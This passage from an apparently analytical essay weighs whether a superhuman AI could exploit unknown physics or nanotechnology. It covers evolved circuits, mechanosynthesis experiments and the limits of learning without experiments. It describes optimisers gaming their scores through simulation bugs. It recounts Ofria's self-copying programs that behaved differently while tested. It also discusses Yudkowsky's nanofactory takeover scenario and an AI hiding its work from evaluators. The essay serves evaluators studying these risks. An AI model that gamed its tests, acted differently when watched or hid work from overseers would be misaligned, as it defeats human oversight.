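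In earlier experiments, Layzell's oscilloscope also became part of some circuits, which worked only while it was attached because current flowed to ground through it. One oscillator stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. It worked again after the computer reloaded the circuit, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order.

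Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides which influences to include, and nobody would have included the radio emissions of the laboratory's computers. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sense this way, made by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask in 1958. Pask passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of iron grew between the electrodes. By supplying more current when the threads responded as he wanted, he trained the dish in about half a day to distinguish a sound of 50 hertz from one of 100. That two specialists could name only two such devices by 2002 suggests the effect was either rare or seldom looked for.

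### When the test is a simulation

Researchers usually run these searches in software because that is faster than building things, and the searches then find flaws in the software. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often this happens, but the anecdotes show that it takes many forms.

One program had to stop aircraft gently as they landed on a ship. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Physicists looking for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms got one with every atom at the same point in space. In a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one program won many games by playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards to include it,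 ran out of memory and crashed. These wins are a real but less spectacular counterpart to Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe player that wins by acting outside the rules.

Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the evaluators' problem. He studied small programs that copied themselves, and wanted to stop them from getting faster at it. After each mutation, he tested the new program separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the survivors stopped copying when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but programs that used their faster method only some of the time could still pass. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population. The programs were not aware of the test, but deleting those that failed was enough to favour those that behaved differently during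 it.

Thompson's circuit worked because it relied on the chip's real behavior. The overflow existed only in faulty software, so an aircraft that relied on it would have been torn apart.

### Detectors and chips that experts struggle to explain

A search that uses an accurate simulator can find designs that surprise experts but should still work in reality. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. The American observatory LIGO detects them by comparing laser light from two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long.

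The physicists began with a large grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources, described by up to several hundred numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so a program could change the layout by adjusting the numbers. An established simulator, Finesse, calculated how sensitive each design would be at 100 frequencies. When the physicists tested fewer frequencies, the program produced designs that had narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies and were of little use at others.

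In about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search found 50 designs that beat a planned successor to LIGO, even after the physicists had tuned that successor for the same task. The improvement was about three- to fivefold in the targeted frequency ranges. These figures exclude noise from heat, which was unacceptably high in simplified versions of some designs until the physicists lengthened the shortest light paths.

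Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO's design, told Quanta Magazine that he would have called such a design "ridiculous" if a student had brought it to him (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). The team took months to understand it. The program had added a three-kilometre ring for the light to circulate in, which probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Another design uses ten-gram mirrors that the light pushes. In the simulation, these mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues call this a new generalisation of a known effect.

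Adhikari's reaction resembles that of the reviewer in Yudkowsky's definition, who sees the whole plan and expects it to fail. But Finesse contains only physics that people had already written down, so the search could find only unknown consequences of that physics, not an equivalent of Thompson's unexplained timing. Finesse also gave the physicists a reason to believe the design would work before they understood it.

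Nobody has built these detectors, but a design from another of Mario Krenn's searches has worked in the laboratory. His software found a simpler way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. Krenn was convinced it was wrong, but a mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University confirmed it experimentally, as Quanta Magazine reports.

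Engineers at Princeton use a similar method for wireless chips. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, describes a program that designs the metal structures that guide and filter radio waves on a chip. Human designers usually start from standard templates, but the program can use shapes that look random, and it reduces weeks of skilled work to hours. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, told Wireless Design Online (2025).

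The program's designs come from the ordinary theory of electromagnetism. *Does This Count as Alien Technology?* explains that the program relies on a neural network that stands in for slow electromagnetic simulations. Sengupta's remark is therefore not a claim about unknown physics, though people cannot look at the shape of a design and say what each part is for. They can still simulate the finished design or measure the chip, and they need to, because the program sometimes adds elements that do not work, according to SciTechDaily.

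### From blind search to planning

Engineers keep logic gates digital so that they can predict what a large circuit will do. Thompson's search loaded each circuit and measured the result instead of predicting it, so it could use behaviour too complicated for anyone to calculate. This is strong evidence for part of premise 3, since it shows that a physical effect can be used without a theory of it. It does not show that an intelligent system could do this far more easily than a blind search.

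But the blind search had a quarter of a million trials on the real chip, which a planner may lack. It also depended on a score that rewarded tiny improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, failed. A planner tests most of its options in a model of the world, as Krenn's program did, and can miss whatever the model leaves out. A brilliant planner with only the manufacturer's description of the FPGA would have been less likely to find Thompson's circuit than his simple program was. It might also have relied on an error in its model, like the one that let carbon atoms share a point, and produced a plan that failed.

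A planner with access to the chip would be in a much better position. It could read that neighbouring wires affect each other, guess that this might be useful for timing, and test that guess. It could also run a blind search. It would probably need far fewer trials than Thompson did, but none of these experiments shows how many fewer.

An AI would also have to make the effect reliable. A tone detector that loses 7% of its score on a new patch of silicon still works fairly well, but a plan that has to work the first time on somebody else's machine might fail after such a loss. Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped the search would then settle on effects that all chips of that type share, but he was not certain it would. To exploit such an effect elsewhere, an AI would need similar practice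 on varied hardware, so evaluators should consider how much equipment it can experiment on as well as how intelligent it is.

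## Has molecular nanotechnology been shown to be possible?

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology explained how it should work decades before anyone could carry out even the first steps, whereas Thompson's circuit worked before anyone could explain it.

In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed making complicated objects by mechanosynthesis, in which a machine forms chemical bonds by moving reactive molecules to chosen positions. Chemists usually let molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes molecular assemblers, machines that would use mechanosynthesis to build objects, possibly including copies of themselves. The more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a nanofactory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry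 the parts to larger devices, which would assemble them into products big enough to pick up.

Drexler expected such factories to be very fast. If a robot arm a metre long takes a second to swing, an arm a million times shorter that moves at the same speed takes a microsecond. Each swing moves less material, but the arm also weighs less, so the small factory would make its own weight in products a million times faster. A machine that copied itself would multiply exponentially. Fifty doublings would turn a trillionth of a gram, about the mass of a bacterium, into a kilogram.

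Molecular nanotechnology became the standard example of a technology that an AI might reach before people do. It needs no new laws of physics, it would give its owner great physical power, and progress in it seems to depend more on clever design than on money or territory. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky offers it as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do. In his scenario, an unwitting person mixes proteins for the AI, and these form a crude first nanofactory, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria". The bacteria copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer.

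Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". The pseudonymous physicist titotal, who simulates matter at the nanometre scale, traced it to a tweet from September 2021 and found no use of it in the scientific literature (*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, 2023). To most chemists, diamondoids are small cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, the simplest of which is adamantane. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology use the word for almost any very stiff solid, even sapphire, which contains no carbon.

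### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work because of what he called the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems. The fat fingers problem was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and the "fingers" a machine would need to control each of them could not all fit in the space, since they would be made of atoms too. The sticky fingers problem was that an atom held by a finger would bond to it and could not be released.

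Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the exchange that followed. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule, whose atoms are already bonded together, and would only have to put it in the right place. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins there, also work without such fingers.

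Smalley replied to Drexler's comparison with enzymes that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water destroys, or crystals of silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant a chemistry as selective as that of enzymes but without water, Smalley asked what it was.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Machines would replace the solvent and random motion of ordinary chemistry. They would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and they could hold the right molecules in the best position as these vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. For well-chosen molecules, he expected a million reactions per second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

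Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Every atom in a reaction has to follow a suitable path, but a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work this way.

Smalley's argument about water was weak. As Drexler pointed out, chemists already made diamond and semiconductors from gases without enzymes, and biochemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents. Smalley's point about wrong reactions was much better. Drexler could answer it only with calculations, and could not name a sequence of reactions that anyone had carried out in the way he described. But Smalley was wrong to treat the lack of a working example as a silent admission that none was possible. In the same year, as titotal mentions,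 another group moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council provided one in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 assessment of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular nanotechnology systems could perform, or their speed, error rates and efficiency. It did not call the technology impossible, and it favoured funding research that could connect the theory to experiments.

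Other critics accepted that molecular machines can work, since cells are full of them, but doubted that Drexler's designs would. The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that cells succeed because they exploit the constant jostling and stickiness of molecules, which Drexler's stiff machines would have to resist. He also doubted that tiny pieces of diamond would keep their designed shapes, because atoms at a surface tend to rearrange.

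Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, raised practical objections to molecular nanotechnology in a 2004 debate with a supporter. His group moved single molecules on silicon with the tip of a microscope, and he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. He considered even the most basic reaction on the theorists' list nearly impossible in practice, and asked how one molecular tool would find another.

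### Ten months with diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who built on Drexler's work, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They never had as much money as they wanted, and almost all their collaborators were theorists.

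One of their studies considered the smallest useful task, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The tool was a set of diamond-like cages whose two germanium atoms held the carbon pair. According to density functional theory, the approximate method described earlier, the system's energy would fall by about 3 eV when the carbon touched the surface, so the pair would attach readily. Removing the tool would then take about 5 eV, which a machine could supply by pulling.

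Pulling the tool away does not determine which bonds break, and the carbon had lower energy if it came away with the tool. In simulations of the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave its carbon behind in four out of five runs, and a silicon version failed every time. The theorists had found the sticky fingers problem in their own calculations. A later paper called the analysis too simple and reported simulations in which the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal finds that surprising but does not claim to know enough about such simulations to judge. The first study also predicted that two tools could fuse if they touched, or one could strip hydrogen from the other and become useless.

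Despite his doubts, Moriarty thought the question worth testing and joined the project, which began its experiments in 2008. His group, the only experimental one, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poorly resolved images. He told titotal that the main difficulty was the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a blunted tip by pressing it gently into the surface, which gives it a fresh silicon end. Diamond is too hard for this, so each repair meant moving the tip to a piece of metal and back. Good diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare, whereas a silicon crystal needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C.

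The group had more success after moving to silicon. Atoms on one common silicon surface form tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. By pulling on an atom with the tip, the researchers could reverse the tilt, which gave them a mechanical switch two atoms wide. But the group writes in a review of its work (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*) that in hundreds of attempts on the surface's natural pattern, it never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour. The researchers also tried and failed to pass a single hydrogen atom from the tip to the silicon, which two other groups managed in 2017.

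titotal concluded in September 2023 that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", and that at its current rate a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Moriarty added that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with such a microscope.

But the theorists had kept working. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post on the blog Somewhereville, the chemist Damian Allis recalls that their papers ended in 2011 and that a great many patent applications followed. Freitas and Merkle were by then working with CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and they received a patent on methods of mechanosynthesis in 2023, the year in which titotal wrote. As with row hammer, even a careful reader of the scientific journals would have missed this work, which could have been found in patents.

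### Turning the microscope around

CBN Nano's experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal tip across a surface and applies a small voltage, so that electrons cross the gap. The current depends so steeply on distance that the microscope can image single atoms, and that one protruding atom on the tip carries nearly all the current. Alonso Perez and colleagues show an electron microscope picture of a badly mangled tip that they had used for long periods to image and move single atoms. Tips like this are good enough for imaging but bad for chemistry, because the experimenter doesn't know which atoms are at the end, and those atoms change whenever the tip touches something.

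In August 2025 the company's researchers published their first paper on molecules that can serve as tools. They deposited a simple germanium compound on silicon. Each molecule attached to the surface by three legs and held up a fourth group that could react. Four months later, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the roles of tip and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top, tens of nanometres wide, on which they build. The surface below holds scattered tall tool molecules. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the probe.

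Chemists make the tool molecules in bulk, so they all have the same known structure. Each has a rigid cage, three legs that attach to the silicon, and a germanium atom at the top that carries two carbon atoms and a protective cap of iodine. Some molecules land upside down, but these look fainter in images, and the researchers avoid them. The researchers change tools by moving the probe to another molecule.

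In their first demonstration, they removed one chosen hydrogen atom from the probe. They knocked the iodine off a tool with about 4 volts, which left a very reactive end, and lined it up with the hydrogen atom. Then they set the voltage to zero and brought the two together, going 50 picometres (about a third of the length of a typical carbon bond) deeper on each attempt. They calculated that the hydrogen atom at first faces an energy barrier of 1.2 eV, which shrinks and then disappears as the gap closes, so the atom can move across even at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

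### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the company reported that it could also add atoms (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The researchers began with a silicon probe covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove, which left two silicon atoms free to bond. They then brought a tool without its iodine cap up to the probe until the tool's outer carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool back, the bond between carbon and germanium usually broke, and the two carbon atoms settled across the groove. They repeated this to make an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms.

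They could also add a second pair of carbon atoms to the first, making a chain of four. Nobody had reported this structure on silicon before. To test how reliable the method was, they built two such chains side by side in four steps and repeated each step many times.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
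| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the outcomes are independent, about 70% of attempts would complete all four steps. The most common known failure, seen in 9 of the 351 trials, was the tool taking a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site.

The tool's success depended heavily on how the surface was prepared. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials, or 54%, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom with carbon to make a stronger bond. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to remove about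 ten atoms in an L shape. In another pattern, one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, which they then removed.

The microscope does not show directly which atoms have bonded to which, so Cowie and colleagues identify their structures by comparing the images with simulated ones, checking how images of the tool changed after use, and ruling out known defects. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) provides some further support, because it describes how researchers at the same company made the same arrangement of two carbons from ordinary gases.

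The history of the field gives some reason for caution. In 2013 a group published images with lines that seemed to show hydrogen bonds between molecules, and Moriarty's group had similar images. Researchers later found that a flexible molecule on the end of the microscope's tip could produce such lines where there was no bond. Alonso Perez and colleagues conclude that the most misleading images are often the ones that confirm what people expect. CBN Nano used a different kind of microscope and has several kinds of evidence, whereas the 2013 group relied mainly on one. The identifications are probably right, but they are the part of the work that most needs to be checked by another laboratory.

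### What the results settle

The experiments refute Smalley's claim in its general form. He said that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, but in these trials it caused the right one at least 84% of the time on the prepared surface, which was dry silicon in a vacuum, with nothing like an enzyme. The tool needed no extra fingers to guide the other atoms, and it usually released the carbon it was carrying. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics website, correctly concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental barriers, at least in these systems. The essay is openly sympathetic to Drexler, since its readers hope that such machines will one day repair frozen bodies.

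Smalley's narrower claim, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, has held up better. At present the company can remove hydrogen or silicon, attach a carbon pair to silicon, and attach another pair to the first. The bare silicon results also support his view that small differences in the surroundings decide which reaction occurs. Drexler answered that one should then change the conditions or the molecules. The researchers did this twice, and it worked both times, but only after they had built something to test the changes on.

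### What is still missing

Drexler's factory would perform a million operations per second, many of them in parallel. CBN Nano's researchers perform one at a time and take images before and after each. A cubic micrometre of diamond, about the volume of a bacterium, contains about 1.8 × 10^11 carbon atoms. If one instrument could place a pair of atoms every minute, which would be fast given the imaging, it would take about 170,000 years to build that much diamond, compared with about a day at a million pairs per second.

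Errors matter more as the structures grow. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 0.07%. Inspection and repair can help a great deal, since the researchers can see a fault before they build on it, but every inspection takes time. Even if 100 out of 100 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too high for a machine with millions of parts.

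All of this work takes place in an ultra-high vacuum, at 77 kelvin or below. The products might still work at room temperature, just as computer chips are made under conditions in which no computer could operate. But these conditions make it harder to see how a bacterium-sized machine could do the same chemistry while drifting through the air, as Yudkowsky's would have to.

The largest continuous piece of carbon the company has built so far is a chain of four atoms attached to a silicon surface, which isn't diamond and has no moving parts. The company also hasn't taken a step towards self-copying. Chemists make the tool molecules in ordinary flasks, each molecule delivers its carbon once, and people built the laboratory microscope that positions them. A factory that copied itself would have to make its own tools, reload them and supply its own energy and raw materials.

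Finally, all the results come from one company, which hopes to sell the technology and has applied for patents. It keeps most of its data private, though it offers to consider requests from academics. There has been little outside comment. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, a short report for the engineering site Hackaday, Posch (2026) calls the May results a step forward but not yet a molecular assembler.

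A group such as Moriarty's would be the most qualified outside judge of the company's work, but its September 2026 review does not mention that work. The review reports that the Nottingham researchers had started to build copper clusters by lowering single atoms from a tip. They could make a compact triangle of three atoms this way, which they could not do by sliding atoms along the surface. They still rarely managed to deposit several single atoms in a row, although other groups do so more consistently.

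### Would an AI get there much faster?

Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI could take over control of the tip and, most ambitiously, how close anyone can come to Drexler's nanofactory. Some AI control of the tip already exists. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to lift molecules out of a layer one by one and to move single silver atoms. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials. Such systems could speed up the work by running a microscope day and night. But Moriarty's group thinks that anything like atomically precise manufacturing would also need software that can interpret the microscope's images and select the next step.

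In response to titotal's article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that slow progress by a few underfunded researchers tells us little about what a million cooperating superintelligences could do in a few years. He gave the superintelligences a roughly 50% chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, which he called a wild guess, but only about a 5% chance that it would consist of diamondoid. titotal was at least 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, but gave a diamondoid one no more than a 10% chance.

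They disagreed mainly about laboratories. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because an AI would have to either work at the pace of its human assistants or wait years for people to build an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo replied that people would only have to do the physical work under the AI's direction, and that with a whole country's help it might build such a laboratory in less than a year or two. He conceded that secrecy would slow it down considerably. This matters to evaluators because an AI that hides its work from them poses a very different danger from one with a country's help.

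CBN Nano's work provides some evidence about what could have been worked out without experiments. When the researchers pull the tool away from the silicon, either the germanium-carbon bond or the silicon-carbon bond can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.200 and 5.139 eV, respectively. By these figures, the silicon bond should break first and the carbon should leave with the tool, but in the experiments the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon. The two figures differ by about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than half the average error of the best conventional method in the test described earlier, so a calculation of this kind could not have settled which bond would break. A better calculation might have, and an AI could have found one, but the AI would still have needed an experiment to know that its answer was right.

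In 2003, Drexler expected suitable reactions to be as reliable as a computer's switches, and Smalley expected most of them to go wrong. The measured yields on the prepared surface, 84% to 97%, fall between their predictions. Both men knew the relevant physics and chemistry, yet an evaluator who had asked either of them about a plan that relied on mechanosynthesis would have received a confident and misleading answer. Another two decades of argument would probably not have changed this. The yields became measurable because many people (the paper that introduced the inverted microscope has 60 authors) learned to etch silicon pyramids, clean them repeatedly at 1,200°C and make molecules that stand upright on three legs.

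## How much can be learned without new experiments?

titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about nanofactories largely because they disagreed about how much laboratory work an AI could skip. Premise 2, that a superhuman system could find new regularities before people do, raises the same question for every science. A machine that could find them by thinking about published results would need no equipment, and its evaluators would have no experiments to notice.

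Yudkowsky argued for the power of thought in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, and over about a month and a half they transmit some four million bits, which encode a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. Physicists use the pictures to work out much of the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants are running ours as a simulation. The inhabitants think very slowly and are not very bright. The humans talk them into providing internet access, read their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing vials of something like protein, which assembles itself into tiny machines. All of this takes three days by the inhabitants' clocks.

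Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

The people in the story still depend on new data, though. After years of study, two theories of the first picture remain, and the best minds on Earth cannot choose between them until they see the first 128 bits of the second picture. People also learn the other universe's physics partly from reports of experiments done there. The story makes a good case that a better mind could learn far more from the same observations, but its characters always have observations to learn from.

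### Six ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their 2025 book. They accept that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology a thousand times faster. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast, cutting it to 1.2 hours. Even with an infinitely fast car, the trip would take an hour because of the time spent in the shop.

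They argue that research is less constrained than shopping, because a thinker can reduce the need for tests. It can:

- notice that past observations already contain the answer
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel
- run several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards
- build something that does the testing faster, such as a bacterium that makes a whole set of candidate drugs from one order
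- prepare for the ten likeliest answers, and build a device that works whichever is true.

Only the first and last of these avoid testing. Engineers did something like the last in 1977, when they launched an early navigation satellite with a relativistic clock correction that they could switch on or off. But this works only if someone has already thought of the right answer, and the designers of Castle Bravo could not have prepared for an effect that was missing from their calculations.

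The other four still need a laboratory, though for less time. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in its last two years, with better methods and equipment. This is a fair example of clever people removing a bottleneck, but it took them more than a decade and a lot of new machinery.

### Thinkism

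The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Thinkism* (2008), a blog post by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly was answering a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email and has a working nanodevice a few days later. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He expected little to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything published about them, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Collecting the data takes days, months or years, because experiments can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to check them against real cells.

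The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He thinks that people who fear AI confuse it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real system, he argues, has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and only as fast as events happen. Knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and running an algorithm faster does not replace that. Reading the whole internet would not be enough either, because any collection of data is finite.

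This last point is weak, because a finite library can still hold far more than anyone has learned from it. Yudkowsky had already argued in *That Alien Message* that the existence of a limit doesn't mean it is near what we are used to.

Kelly also goes too far when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new" without a particle collider. In 1931 Dirac predicted the positron from his own equation, a year before anyone identified one. Kelly could reply that physicists did not know positrons existed until they had seen one. Much of the dispute is about the difference between having the right hypothesis and knowing that it is right.

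### What a bit of data can settle

Picking out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits. With 1,024 hypotheses, ten yes-or-no answers are enough if each rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, because 2^10 = 1,024. A million hypotheses need about 20 answers. A 640 by 480 webcam picture with 24 bits per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits. By that count, one picture could contain enough information to pick out a theory from a list far longer than anyone could write down, which is why Yudkowsky thinks people waste nearly all their data.

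But a bit helps only if the hypotheses disagree about it. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two theories, A and B, after someone has seen data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the data. The second compares how probable each theory made the data. If both theories made the data equally probable, that fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how much data there is or how cleverly anyone analyses it. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes in the story that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

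Suppose a webcam films an apple as it falls one metre. In theory A, everything falls with the same acceleration everywhere, 9.8 metres per second squared. Theory B is Newton's, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre:

a(h) = 9.8 × [R / (R + h)]²

Here h is the height above the ground and R is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres. Over one metre, the acceleration in theory B changes by about three parts in ten million. At the end of the fall, the apple's predicted positions in the two theories differ by about 260 nanometres. If 480 rows of pixels cover the metre, each row covers about two millimetres, which is about 8,000 times too coarse. Averaging millions of falls would reduce the random errors but not remove air resistance, which reaches one or two per cent of the apple's weight by the end of the fall.

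The Moon's motion distinguishes the two theories. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so its acceleration should be 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared, under theory B, but still 9.8 under theory A. Its actual acceleration, calculated from its distance and the length of the month, is 0.0027. A rough measurement in the right place is therefore more useful than any number of films of apples. But this example also supports Yudkowsky, because the Greek astronomer Hipparchus had estimated the Moon's distance about 1,800 years before Newton used it.

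titotal's 2023 essay on the falling apple lists alternatives to Newton's law of gravity that a webcam could not rule out. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other, which if anything is evidence against Newton's law. Under that law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were made with computer graphics software, so no analysis could have extracted the true law of gravity from them.

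The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. Einstein began from the thought that nobody inside a closed box can tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a mind that considered the spaceship might well arrive at general relativity as one possibility. The claim may therefore be literally true. titotal replies that a hypothesis matters only if it can be used to achieve something. That is the right standard for premise 3, because a machine that cannot choose among ten theories of gravity cannot safely act on any of them.

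### Mercury

Yudkowsky and Soares give a stronger example of old data containing an answer. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure in 1915. Careful thinkers therefore did not need to wait for the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the rule of counting only new observations a crutch for people who cheat or fool themselves, and says a better reasoner could discard it.

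This is largely right, but Mercury's orbit had other explanations. Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, as he had when he correctly predicted Neptune. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit would also fit if gravity weakened as 1/r^2.00000016 instead of 1/r². Astronomers searched for the planet without success, and in 1903 better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out Hall's law. Even before then, Bayes' rule would have favoured Einstein's theory over Hall's law, because Einstein had no number to adjust, while Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury.

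Choosing between theories is only one reason to do an experiment. If Carroll is right, physicists already have the laws that govern a cell or an alloy. They still experiment on both because exact calculation takes too much computing power and they seldom know exactly what is in the sample, so they measure what they can't calculate. Yudkowsky sets this difficulty aside by appealing to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every hypothesis a computer could represent. The method needs infinite computing power, so it gives an upper limit on what can be learned from the data, and a real machine might learn much less from them.

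### Chaos

There are also things that a machine could not predict for long even with the right laws and plenty of computing power. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, base this limit on chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

The number λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, it lasts for a time

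T = (1/λ) × ln[E / error(0)]

Each tenfold improvement in the initial measurement adds the same amount, (ln 10)/λ, to T, though each may be much harder to achieve than the last. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages.

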